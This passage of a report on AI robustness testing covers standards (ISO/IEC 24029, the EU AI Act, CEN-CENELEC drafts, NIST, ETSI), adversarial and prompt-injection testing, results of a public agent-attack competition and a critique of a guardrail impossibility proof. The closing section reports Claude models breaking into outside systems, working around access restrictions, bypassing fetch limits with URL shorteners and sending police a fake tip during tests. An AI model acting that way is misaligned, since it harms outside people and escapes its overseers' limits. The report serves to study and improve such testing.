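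The apparent benefit of compression is harder to trust. HEART's tutorial explains that the software cannot calculate gradients through the compression step, so the engineer attacks the detector without its defence. The workaround that Athalye and colleagues used on similar image-cleaning defences would probably bring the score below 0.27. The tutorial's code, if run in the order shown, also replaces the original reference detections with detections from attacked images before it tests the defence, so the 0.08 and 0.27 may not be measured against the same reference.

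The tutorial then uses a printed-style patch, a small circle of strong colours that compression is less likely to erase, but gives no score for it. The code never runs the defended detector on the patched image and draws boxes that the undefended detector found before the attack, so the example does not show that the patch defeats compression. A separate guide, HEART's *How To Simulate Patch Attacks*, warns that a patch can also work just by covering the target. Testers can check for this by repeating the test with a plain patch of the same size in the same place.

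These teaching examples are small so that they run quickly. For a real release decision, the drone team would need hundreds of labelled images from the places where it expects to fly, and would run the haze and attack tests on the same detector. It would also need a PGD attack with many steps, an attack designed for any defence it plans to use, and photographs of real patches.

### How widely the tools are used

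JATIC began looking for suppliers in November 2022. In *DoD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation*, Bennet (2022) reported a call for prototypes dealing with object detection and image classification. Kitware later received a one-year award of $2.2 million to continue work on NRTK and a tool that highlights the parts of an image behind a model's decision. At that point, Kitware still described wider use across DoD as a goal.

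The set of JATIC-compatible software appears to be growing. checkmaite's *NRTK Tutorial* describes an application that runs NRTK, and DataEval, another JATIC tool, checks datasets and monitors for drift after deployment. CDAO also lists JATIC among its recommended testing resources. The public documentation and compatible tools show that teams can use JATIC, but none of these organisations says how many users it has, how many models have been tested or how many releases a JATIC result has blocked.

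CDAO aimed its products at ordinary test teams, hoping to help testers with no AI expertise reach "an ~80-90% solution" (*Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems*, slides, 2024). That seems achievable when testing for haze, where a tester can adjust one setting and look at the images. It is riskier when testing against attacks, because a beginner who copies the tutorial's one-step settings could easily approve a weak model.

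Buyers do not always ask for robustness results. In a September 2025 request for computer-vision models, the UxSAI programme (2025) asked for scores above 85% on precision, recall and F1, which combines the two. It asked suppliers only to describe their models' ability to handle changes in weather, lighting and terrain, "if applicable". A supplier could therefore meet the 85% threshold on clear images with a detector that fails in haze. The developmental testing guidebook cautions against relying on general scores such as F1, because missed targets and false alarms rarely matter equally on a mission.

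The requirements may change. DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing, said in its *2025 Annual Report* (2025) that it would overhaul testing policy, guidance and manuals. It also plans to draw on evidence from contractors' tests and from the security authorisation process. Any robustness results that teams have produced could then remain useful after the authorisation decision.

### Whether AI needs new gates

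A team could reasonably keep its existing gates and treat the model as one more component. The Tailoring Guide takes a similar approach, applying the department's usual authorisation process to AI with an adjusted list of controls. Officials already understand that process, and an extra approval would slow every release. The National Academies also consider strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks, because an attacker often has to break into a system before reaching its model.

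According to the testing guidebook, ordinary software tests are enough for AI that follows rules written by people, but not for machine learning, where small changes in an input can cause large errors. Cyber defence cannot prevent errors caused by fog, or by a patch that an enemy puts on a truck without accessing DoD's network. The National Academies add that Air Force testing cannot cover every possible breach of an AI model, so they recommend several layers of defence and testing for declining performance while the model is in use.

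The existing approval gates can probably stay if the evidence they require changes. The authorisation package already has a place for the model's test results. For the drone detector, an official could require a curve showing how performance changes with haze, the result of a strong adaptive attack, and a stated limit for each, then refuse the package if any were missing. Someone with enough expertise to recognise a weak test would have to set the limits.

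## Standards, laws and official guidance

Standards bodies have left robustness limits for AI almost entirely to the organisations that build the models. In other fields, a standard can set the limit itself. A standard for bicycle helmets, for example, can define the technical terms (a vocabulary), describe how to drop a helmet onto an anvil and measure the shock (a test method), require manufacturers to keep records and retest after a design change (a development process), and state the largest shock allowed (a pass mark). For AI robustness, standards bodies have made good progress on vocabulary and process, but less on test methods.

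### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly publish the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report, so it gives background and contains no requirements. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", a definition no real system could meet literally. It also sorts methods for assessing robustness into three groups: statistical methods, which measure results on a dataset; formal methods, which use proofs; and empirical methods, such as field trials and expert judgement.

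Part 1 describes a typical assessment in six steps. The team states its goals and metrics, plans the tests, runs them, analyses the outcome, interprets it and decides whether the system has met the goals. If it has not, the team returns to an earlier step, where it may add goals or change the metrics. Such changes make sense when the test was badly designed, but a team could also use them to find a test that a weak model passes.

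Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) covers formal methods. Unlike Part 1, it is a full standard with requirements, which ISO and IEC mark with "shall". An engineer who wants to prove that a network's answer stays the same must define the permitted inputs, the possible outputs and the exact property to prove. For example, the property could be that the network must still label an image "car" after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. To compare two networks fairly, the engineer must use the same task, input range and property for both. ISO/IEC does not specify how many degrees of rotation a network should withstand.

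Part 3 deals with statistical methods, which cover most of the tests that a factory would run. It is still a draft. ISO/IEC's catalogue showed in June 2026 that voting on it had closed, but that it was still under development. The draft text, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), spreads the work over the life of a system:

1. **At the start**, the team specifies the changes that the system should withstand and sets a threshold for each. If it is too early to choose a number, the team sets one during development, using the system's baseline performance.
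2. **Before release**, the team tests each change separately where possible, then tests meaningful combinations. A road-sign reader would face fog, then poor light, then both.
3. **At deployment**, the team should check whether new hardware or less precise arithmetic has pushed the results past a threshold.
4. **In operation**, the team regularly collects representative data and repeats the assessment with the same thresholds. Riskier systems need more frequent tests.
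5. **If the system keeps learning**, the team tests each update on both the old and the new data.

The second step corrects a common weakness of corruption tests, which usually apply one kind of damage at a time.

The draft also separates unusual conditions within a system's intended use from conditions outside it. For a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany, background noise is an unusual condition within its intended use, while Austrian German is outside it. A change in the mix of users can also lower average accuracy. If the recogniser gets 95% of men's sentences right and 85% of women's, it averages 90% when half the speakers are women, but 87% when four in five are. ISO/IEC would count this as a robustness concern even though the model has not changed.

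Most of the suggested tests produce one of two figures:

performance drop = performance in normal conditions − performance in changed conditions

failure rate = test cases that fail ÷ all test cases

A tester can often calculate the failure rate without labelled data. For a text classifier, the tester can swap neighbouring letters or add a random web address and see whether the answer changes. For either figure, the team must choose a threshold before the test, and the system counts as robust in that respect if the result is below the threshold. Choosing the threshold in advance improves on the workflow in Part 1.

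The draft is much weaker on attacks. Its two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness suggests counting how many inputs the network misclassifies when an attacker can change them by up to a fixed amount, and names FGSM and PGD among the methods a tester can use. It does not specify the size of the change, the number of steps or the number of starting points. A laboratory could therefore follow the clause with FGSM alone, which is too weak an attack to justify a pass.

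ISO/IEC also suggests that low entropy, meaning consistently confident predictions, is a sign of robustness. This is poor advice where attacks are possible, because extreme confidence can prevent a gradient attack from finding a model's weaknesses.

The series covers only neural networks, so it would not apply to a fraud classifier built from decision trees. ISO and IEC are preparing a broader series on testing AI, numbered 42119, with a planned part on red teaming. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an official list from Luxembourg, showed the 42119 series as still under development in July 2026.

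### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC standards are voluntary unless a law, customer or contract requires them. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life.

A system is high-risk if it does one of the sensitive jobs listed in the Act, such as sorting job applicants, or is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A bank's model that scores people's creditworthiness would be high-risk, but the payment classifier would not, because the Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The reply-drafting model probably would not be high-risk either. The Act does not apply to the drone detector if it is used only for military purposes.

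Article 15 of the EU AI Act treats accidents and attacks separately. The robustness rules require a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which a provider can achieve with backups or fail-safe plans. Systems that keep learning also need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become new training data. The cybersecurity rules require a system to resist outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidential information and flaws in the model. Adversarial robustness therefore falls mainly under cybersecurity, and a compliance team that reads only the robustness paragraph will miss it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck,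 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in both sets of rules.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 15 contains no parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds. The Act leaves the Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers can choose their own thresholds, but Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect.

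These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Under a separate duty, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to carry out and document adversarial testing since August 2025.

The detail for high-risk systems is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it has met the duties the standard covers. The presumption begins only after the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal. Providers may also show compliance in other ways.

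The European standards bodies accepted the Commission's request for standards in May 2023 and were meant to deliver them by the end of April 2025. In July 2026, Luxembourg's list had 18 published documents from the responsible committee and 35 under development. A standard on quality management for the Act was finished, but those on risk management and cybersecurity were not.

### The draft European standard on attacks

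*Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), from May 2026, is the draft on cybersecurity from CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies. Under the draft, a provider first works out how and where its system will operate, then identifies vulnerabilities, threats and risks, chooses measures, tests them and documents the results. The draft covers measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five kinds of attack or flaw named in Article 15, and has a separate clause on threats to generative AI.

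Clause 11 deals with testing. The table puts its main subjects beside the questions that they raise for the bank's reply-drafting model.

| Subject in clause 11 | Question for the bank |
|---|---|
| Life-cycle triggers | Which changes, such as retraining or a new filter, call for another test? |
| Types of cybersecurity testing | Which kinds of test does this model need? |
| Poisoning resistance | How many poisoned conversations would change the model's behaviour? |
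| Adversarial testing | Which attacks are relevant, and how will the tester run them? |
| Attacker knowledge | Could the attacker have the weights, or only see replies? |
| Confidentiality | Can someone extract customers' details from the model? |
| Model or algorithm exploitation | Does the model's design or configuration contain a flaw that an attacker could use? |
| Composite and red-team testing | What could an attacker do by combining several methods? |
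| Acceptance criteria | Which results are good enough for release? |

The bank should assume that outside attackers have the weights of its base model, because it downloaded them from a public hub. It should plan the poisoning test around the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage, as the results from Souly and colleagues suggest. It can take the life-cycle triggers from the retesting rules described earlier.

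Acceptance criteria are the hardest part. CEN-CENELEC says that the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. The clause on acceptance criteria shares a single page with four other headings, so there is little room for limits tailored to credit scoring, medical images and all the other high-risk uses. Objective criteria can also differ between organisations. One bank could require no leaks in 5,840 independent attempts, while another could require no leaks in 300, which is equally objective but far easier to meet.

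*AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228), another CEN-CENELEC draft in the same programme, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The cybersecurity draft also lets a provider use an alternative, justified in the technical documentation, when a technique is not reasonably attainable for a certain kind of system. CEN-CENELEC needs to allow some flexibility because nobody can run a formal verifier on a large language model. However, a provider could also use the same provision to avoid an expensive test.

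The definitions may also cause trouble. An adversarial example is an input with a "small perturbation", while model evasion covers any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A tester who relied on the first definition could omit stickers on stop signs from an adversarial test. Direct and indirect prompt injection are defined separately and don't require a small change to the input, which suits language models better.

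The draft was due for public comment in August 2025 but was not released until May 2026. In Germany, the comment period ran until 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from DIN, the national standards body. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027. Until then, the text may change, and following it gives no presumption of conformity.

### Finding the draft on robustness

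The cybersecurity draft does not cover fog, typing errors or faulty sensors. Providers need another standard for those, and official sources differ on which one.

Many sources still give the number as prEN 18229-2. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, calls that draft "Accuracy and Robustness" in its robustness guide, as does *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry from ISS, Serbia's standards institute. But Luxembourg's July 2026 list gives prEN 18229-2 the title "Transparency", as does CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* on StandICT, a site that tracks standards work. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has a title about accuracy and robustness but a summary about transparency.

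On 4 August 2026, DIN opened projects for two new parts of prEN 18229: Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness. StandICT also lists Part 4 as the accuracy draft. The committee has apparently split the old Part 2 into these two parts and reused its number for transparency. The current robustness draft is therefore prEN 18229-5, and references to prEN 18229-2 in older guides are out of date.

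Providers of credit-scoring and recruitment systems may not have a finished robustness standard when their duties begin on 2 December 2027. That date is only 16 months after the start of the Part 5 project, and the cybersecurity draft reached public comment more than eight months late. The committee can presumably save time by reusing text from the old combined draft. Meanwhile, AESIA's guide offers practical recommendations, but it is not legally binding, and AESIA plans to revise it as the standards develop.

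### Security guides from NIST and ETSI

Several security guides also recommend robustness tests, usually as one item in a longer list. The main US publisher of such guides is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose SP 800-218A, from 2024, adds practices for AI models to an existing guide to secure software development. NIST advises developers to check training data for signs of poisoning and tampering, and to include adversarial samples in training and test data. It also advises them to cover AI models in their testing policies, and lists red teaming and adversarial testing among the options. The guide is voluntary. A factory could use it to decide where the tests belong in its pipeline, but would have to choose the attacks and limits itself.

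NIST's AI 100-2, updated in 2025, mainly defines terms. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and it reviews possible defences. The shared terms help a team write a threat model that outsiders will understand, but the name of an attack does not show how strong it was.

In August 2025, NIST proposed control overlays, documents that would each adapt its catalogue of security controls to one use of AI, such as fine-tuning a predictive model or running an agent. US federal agencies already have to use the catalogue, so the overlays could have more practical effect than NIST's voluntary guides. But the catalogue leaves many values for each organisation to fill in, and an overlay that did the same could require a test without setting a threshold for passing it.

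The European counterpart is EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026). ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies, based it on its own specification from April 2025. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* describes 13 principles across five phases, from secure design to secure end of life. Developers who adopt the standard must test their models in a security assessment before release, and system operators must test their systems before deployment. ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills. The standard goes further than NIST's guide by requiring testing from anyone who claims to follow it, but it does not prescribe particular attacks or a maximum attack success rate.

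ETSI's 2024 technical report TR 104 066 is more useful for the tests themselves. It catalogues methods including metamorphic testing, which checks whether outputs change as they should when the input changes, and differential testing, which compares how different systems respond to the same input. It also covers gradient-based attacks for testers who know everything about the model. The catalogue helps a team notice methods it has overlooked, but two teams can choose different methods from it.

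### Whether two laboratories would agree

Companies sometimes say their robustness checks follow a standard. A useful way to test the claim is to ask whether two competent laboratories, given the same model and document, would run the same test and reach the same verdict.

| Document | What it mainly standardises | Who must follow it | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-1 | Vocabulary, with an overview of methods | Nobody | The team |
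| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Method for proofs | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | The team |
| Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical methods and process | Nobody, while it is a draft | The team |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Legal duties | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider, guided by future standards |
| prEN 18282 | Process for security and testing | Nobody, while it is a draft | Mostly the provider, judging by its structure |
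| NIST SP 800-218A | Development process | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | The developer |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Vocabulary | Nobody | It is not a test |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security process | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | The developer or operator |
| ETSI TR 104 066 | Catalogue of test methods | Nobody | The tester |

Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series comes closest. If two laboratories verify the same network, inputs and property, a correct proof from one rules out a correct counterexample from the other, although either laboratory may run out of time or have a bug in its tool. But if each laboratory chooses its own property, one might test rotations of up to 5 degrees and the other up to 15, and they could easily reach opposite verdicts.

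Under Part 3, two laboratories could reach opposite verdicts on the same model's robustness to attacks, even if they agree on the images, the size of the change made to them and the threshold. The draft allows any form of PGD, and one of the models that Croce and Hein retested looked robust under one form but got every image wrong under another.

The laboratories could also disagree by chance. Suppose an attack causes errors on 6% of all possible images that the model would otherwise get right, and the agreed threshold is a drop of 5 percentage points, so the model should fail. If each laboratory tests its own sample of 400 images, each has about a 17% chance of measuring a drop below 5 points, and they would reach different verdicts about 29% of the time. The draft uses the point-estimate rule from the discussion of release gates, which compares the measured drop with the threshold and makes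 no allowance for this uncertainty. A stricter standard would use the non-inferiority rule instead.

For language models, the laboratories also have to choose a judge, and Gao's comparison showed that judges can disagree widely about the same outputs. A document that tells both laboratories to "perform red teaming" leaves them free to choose the goals, the attacker, the number of attempts and the judge. The Pentagon's tailoring guide leaves similar choices open.

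In one narrow area, the RobustBench leaderboard specifies its tests more precisely than any of these documents. It fixes the dataset, the attack budget and a standard set of attacks, so two laboratories testing the same model should report nearly the same robust accuracy. But the leaderboard has no pass mark, and its results cover only a few kinds of change to a few sets of photographs.

Standards therefore cover the vocabulary of robustness testing and much of the process. A company that says it passed a standard robustness test is making a much stronger claim than that it followed a standard process, and a buyer should ask for the attack, the budget, the number of attempts and the pass threshold.

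### The argument over common pass marks

Any universal pass mark would produce strange results, although it would make that buyer's job easier. Suppose the EU required 60% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench would pass and the best CIFAR-100 model would fail, even though sorting images into 100 categories is harder than sorting them into ten. The rule would mostly reward easy tasks, and it would push developers to give up accuracy on normal inputs for protection against an attack that may never happen.

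Tamponi and colleagues argue more broadly that robustness depends on what has to stay stable and which changes the system will face. They compare two published studies of neural networks that look for disease in medical images. In the first, researchers tested a kidney-cancer classifier with six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. In the second, another group trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in China and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both groups measured how well the classifier separated sick from healthy cases before and after the change, but a good result on one test would be little evidence of a good result on the other.

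This comparison is good evidence that "robust" means little on its own, but weaker evidence that each classifier needed only the test it received. A hospital could also use the kidney classifier on patients or equipment unlike those in its training data, and someone could tamper with a chest X-ray. The researchers chose what to test, and a common standard could have required both tests for each classifier.

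Another reason for caution is that attackers adapt. As with a fixed release gate, developers can learn to pass a published robustness test, and attackers can look for something outside it. A helmet standard can keep the same impact test for years because roads do not adapt to new helmets. Numbers in a robustness standard would also go out of date quickly, since new attacks can defeat a defence within months, while the European drafts have taken more than three years so far.

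The main argument for common limits is that providers now set their own and have a commercial reason to make them lenient. For most of the uses listed in the AI Act, providers also carry out their own conformity assessments. Under Part 3, a provider can call its system robust whether it tolerates a 2-point drop or a 10-point drop. Smaller companies may not know what a reasonable limit is, and would find a number easier to follow than a duty to be "as resilient as possible". Tamponi and colleagues oppose a single rule for all systems, but they also worry that vague standards will lead to superficial compliance.

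They propose a middle course in which general standards set shared terms and principles, and standards for each field list the relevant risks and tests. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended methods and benchmarks, and providers could suggest additions between official updates. The Commission's request to the standards bodies allows for field-specific rules and asks for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on how to apply them. But its Joint Research Centre wants a small number of general standards that are still "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues consider that combination hardly feasible, and the length of the acceptance clause in prEN 18282 suggests they are right.

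The repository would help with outdated tests, but providers' contributions to it would be informative only, so a provider could read about a stronger attack and keep using a weaker one. Some part of the system has to be binding, and the test method is the best candidate. A standard for image classifiers could require a minimum set of attacks, a fixed number of steps and attempts, an adaptive attack on any unusual defence, and a confidence interval for the result. Laboratories would then produce comparable figures, which providers could report to buyers in the instructions required by Article 13.

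Pass marks also make sense where a field is narrow and the harm is well understood. Regulators could set a maximum error rate for road-sign readers at a measured visibility, because fog does not adapt to the test and every car on the same road faces the same conditions. For the bank's customer data, it would be better for regulators to set the acceptable chance of a leak and let the bank calculate how many tests it needs from the number of attempts its system allows. A bank that lets a sender write 1,000 messages before blocking them would then need roughly ten times as many tests without a leak as one that allows 100.

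## Testing deployed systems and how it differs

A bank can decide how many attacks to run on a model before release, but it cannot control how many people attack it afterwards. Those attackers will face the whole deployed system, which includes the model and its prompts, tools, filters, data sources, users and monitoring. Any of these can create a weakness or block an attack. Testing the whole system can expose failures that a pipeline check would miss, but it costs more and can harm people who never agreed to take part.

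### The same model in two tests

For the bank's reply-drafting model, the two kinds of test might compare as follows.

| | Pipeline check | Test of the deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the test | One exact model file, perhaps with copies of its prompts, tools and filters | The model with its live tools, permissions, data and staff |
| What the tester can see | Weights, scores and training records | Replies and their effects, plus logs if the tester works for the bank |
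| Who attacks | Scripts, attacker models and a few specialists | Hired testers, contest participants and real criminals |
| How long | Minutes to days | Weeks, or as long as the system runs |
| What a failure costs | A delayed release | Possibly a real leak, an emergency rollback and harm to outsiders |

Even a careful copy of the system lacks staff reading alerts, a block on senders after 100 messages, and most of the odd material that real customers attach to their complaints. Pipeline testers have the advantage of access to the weights, but testers of the live system may find an input route missing from the test plan, such as an old web form that still sends unfiltered text to the model.

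### Why the results can differ

Suppose version 8 of the bank's model leaked nothing in 6,000 injection attempts at the gate, where the lookup tool returned only the sender's own record. Some injections may have caused the model to request another customer's balance, but the tool blocked the request and the judge recorded no leak. Months later, an engineer lets the tool accept any account number so that staff can deal with joint accounts. The model file still matches its signed test result, but any such injections now work. Counting forbidden requests as well as leaks at the gate would have exposed the problem earlier.

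A system can also block attacks that its model fails to resist. If the model follows one in five injected instructions but the tool returns only the sender's record, no injection can make it look up someone else's balance.

A filter gives less protection than a permission restriction, because an attacker can keep trying until the filter fails once. If an attack works on the model 10% of the time and a filter stops 90% of the attacks that would have worked, each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding. Over 200 independent attempts, the attacker would still have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

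Filters and models can also fail together, since an attacker can search for text that gets past both. In the graphical-interface tests of Claude Opus 4.6 described earlier, safeguards helped, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded within 200 attempts. A release report should give the success rate with and without safeguards, because the rate without them indicates what would happen if a safeguard broke or someone switched it off.

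### What changes after the gate

Robustness can change a lot while ordinary performance hardly changes. This can happen when a model is compressed, which usually means storing each weight with less precision. Suppose a linear classifier has weights (1.6, −0.6) and answers "stop sign" when its score is above zero. For the input (0.3, 0.2), the score is 0.36. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.15 can lower the score by up to 0.15 × (1.6 + 0.6) = 0.33. That leaves a score of at least 0.03, so the answer doesn't change.

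If an engineer rounds the weights to (2, −1), the score on the unaltered input rises to 0.4, so the compressed classifier looks slightly more confident in an ordinary test. But the same attacker can now lower the score by 0.45, to −0.05, and the classifier fails.

Fine-tuning can have much larger effects. In *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps*, Bouras, Korontanis and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They attacked the network with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, then fine-tuned it on images altered by PGD and attacked it with FGSM again. The table shows accuracy when the fine-tuning used the same budget as the attack.

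| FGSM budget | Original model | Fine-tuned model, attacked directly | Fine-tuned model, images made to fool the original | Fine-tuned model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 64.36% | 92.42% | 94.56% | 99.18% |
| 0.20 | 48.36% | 88.57% | 92.86% | 98.96% |
| 0.25 | 33.43% | 83.27% | 89.40% | 98.83% |

At the largest budget, fine-tuning for robustness raised accuracy under attack by about 50 percentage points. A bank that fine-tunes its model on new customer conversations, without aiming for robustness, could make the model less robust and see no sign of it in ordinary accuracy.

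The same attack on the same model can work several times as often inside one coding agent as inside another, as the comparison of Codex and OpenCode showed. A team that moves a tested model to different agent software may therefore be deploying a much less robust system, even if the weights haven't changed.

The inputs to a deployed system can also drift. Customers may start sending transcripts of voice messages, or an operator may move a camera to a foggier city. A monitor can compare new inputs with those from the release test and raise an alert when they differ, even if the right answers for the new inputs are unknown. It is less useful against attackers, who can make an altered input look normal.

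### A month of attacks on 22 agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition that tested agents under much heavier attack than most factories could arrange. It ran on Gray Swan's platform from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI companies. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 language models in 44 scenarios. They made about 1.8 million attempts, 300 times the bank's 6,000 injections before release, and more than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded.

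The agents had simulated tools, memory and written policies. In one scenario, a shopping assistant had information that its user was 14, and participants tried to make it buy a gun. An automated judge ruled on each attempt, and participants could appeal to human experts. Participants had no reason to appeal when the judge wrongly ruled an attempt successful, so the count of successes may be somewhat high.

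About 3.4% of individual attempts succeeded. Zou and colleagues mainly report successes per user session, which can include several attempts. The table separates attacks typed into the chat from those hidden in outside material the agent read.

| Forbidden behaviour | Typed into the chat | Hidden in outside material |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopting a harmful goal | 7.0% | – |
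| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Hidden attacks succeeded almost five times as often overall, and nearly nine times as often when the aim was a prohibited action. This suggests that connecting an agent to a new source of outside text can expose it to attacks that succeed much more often. However, the competition did not test the same agent before and after such a change, and participants chose which route to use, so the tasks and people involved may explain part of the difference.

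Every model repeatedly broke its policy for every forbidden behaviour. Larger or more capable models were not reliably safer, and attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on less robust ones too. Models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. If a bank uses two models from the same company, one to draft replies and the other to check them, a single attack may therefore defeat both.

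The models tested are now old, and newer ones resist injection much better. The competition was also a simulation. Participants averaged about 900 attempts each with no security team watching for patterns, whereas a bank might block a sender after 100. The results are strong evidence that persistent people will find weaknesses in an agent, but they do not measure how likely an attack is to succeed against a particular deployed system.

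### The NIST proof and continuous updating

In June 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev. In Vassilev's view, the proof shows that no limited set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST presented it as support for replacing a one-time security check with continuous monitoring and updating.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It assumes an ideal system with unlimited computing power that accepts text of any length, and a policy that divides prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The guardrails are a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify.

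1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a large number *n*, and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A search program could then go through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs until it found a verified case, and output that prompt.
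4. The search program can be very short. If *n* is a million, storing that number takes 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, it outputs *x* with only 10,020 bits, so the statement about *x* is false.
5. The checker accepts only true statements, so it can never verify this one for any unacceptable prompt.

The argument shows a limit on what a checker can prove about the shortest program that outputs a prompt, whereas a guardrail has to decide whether the prompt is harmful. Suppose a policy forbids exactly the messages that contain the word "bomb", and a filter searches for that word. The filter catches every forbidden message, even though the theorem applies to this policy too. The theorem therefore does not prove NIST's conclusion that some prompt will always get past the guardrails.

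Vassilev gives a second theorem for real systems, which accept only a limited amount of text. One branch of its proof covers the case where short programs can output every unacceptable prompt. In that case the chosen statement is false, so this branch does not establish that there is a true statement the checker fails to verify. Because prompt length is limited, a complete list of forbidden prompts could in principle settle every case. But the list would be impractically long, and Vassilev rightly notes that no organisation could test every possible prompt.

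His advice is still sound. He recommends red teams that keep searching for new attacks, regular updates to the guardrails, and plans to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Practical evidence, including the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues and the competition above, supports this advice better than the theorem does. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) notes that prompt injection became a recurring cause of incidents in working systems during 2025.

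Vassilev's goal is to make a successful attack cost more than attackers can afford. The competition suggests that this was still far off in 2025. Its $171,800 in prizes comes to less than $3 per successful attack, not counting the value of the participants' time.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies more directly to a factory where agents write code. A gatekeeper reads each program and must decide whether it will ever perform a forbidden operation, such as opening a safe. An agent could submit a program that tries to solve a puzzle and opens the safe only if it succeeds. The program is harmless exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and the paper proves that no procedure can confirm this for every puzzle. Monitoring the program as it runs can catch it opening the safe, but can't prove that it never will.

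This is a worst-case result and doesn't give the probability of harm. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty is not typical and comes from programs designed to cause it. A time limit makes every program checkable, but for some programs the check takes almost as long as running them to the limit. The gatekeeper can also avoid the problem by rejecting some harmless programs. For example, a factory could accept only programs that have no access to the operation that opens the safe.

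### Realistic tests and contained tests

Testing an agent on a closed network with fake tools keeps its mistakes inside the test, but makes the test less like the agent's real work. The agent may also recognise that the environment is fake and behave better than it would elsewhere. Connecting the agent to real websites solves both problems, but its mistakes can then affect people outside the test.

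In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into outside companies' systems several times that year during cybersecurity tests. Fortune (2026) reports that in one case, a software package was live for about an hour and reached 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then obtained and used. In another case, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the system was not part of the exercise.

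Failures also occurred in tests that had nothing to do with hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
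- It used URL-shortening services to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude models also filed visa forms during tests, and that the White House now requires disclosure.

Claude sent police in Philadelphia a fake tip about an unsolved homicide, which shows how hard it is to use instructions to contain an agent. According to an AFP report quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), the instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying anything or sending anything destructive. An invented tip does not clearly fall under any of these bans, although most people would know not to send one.

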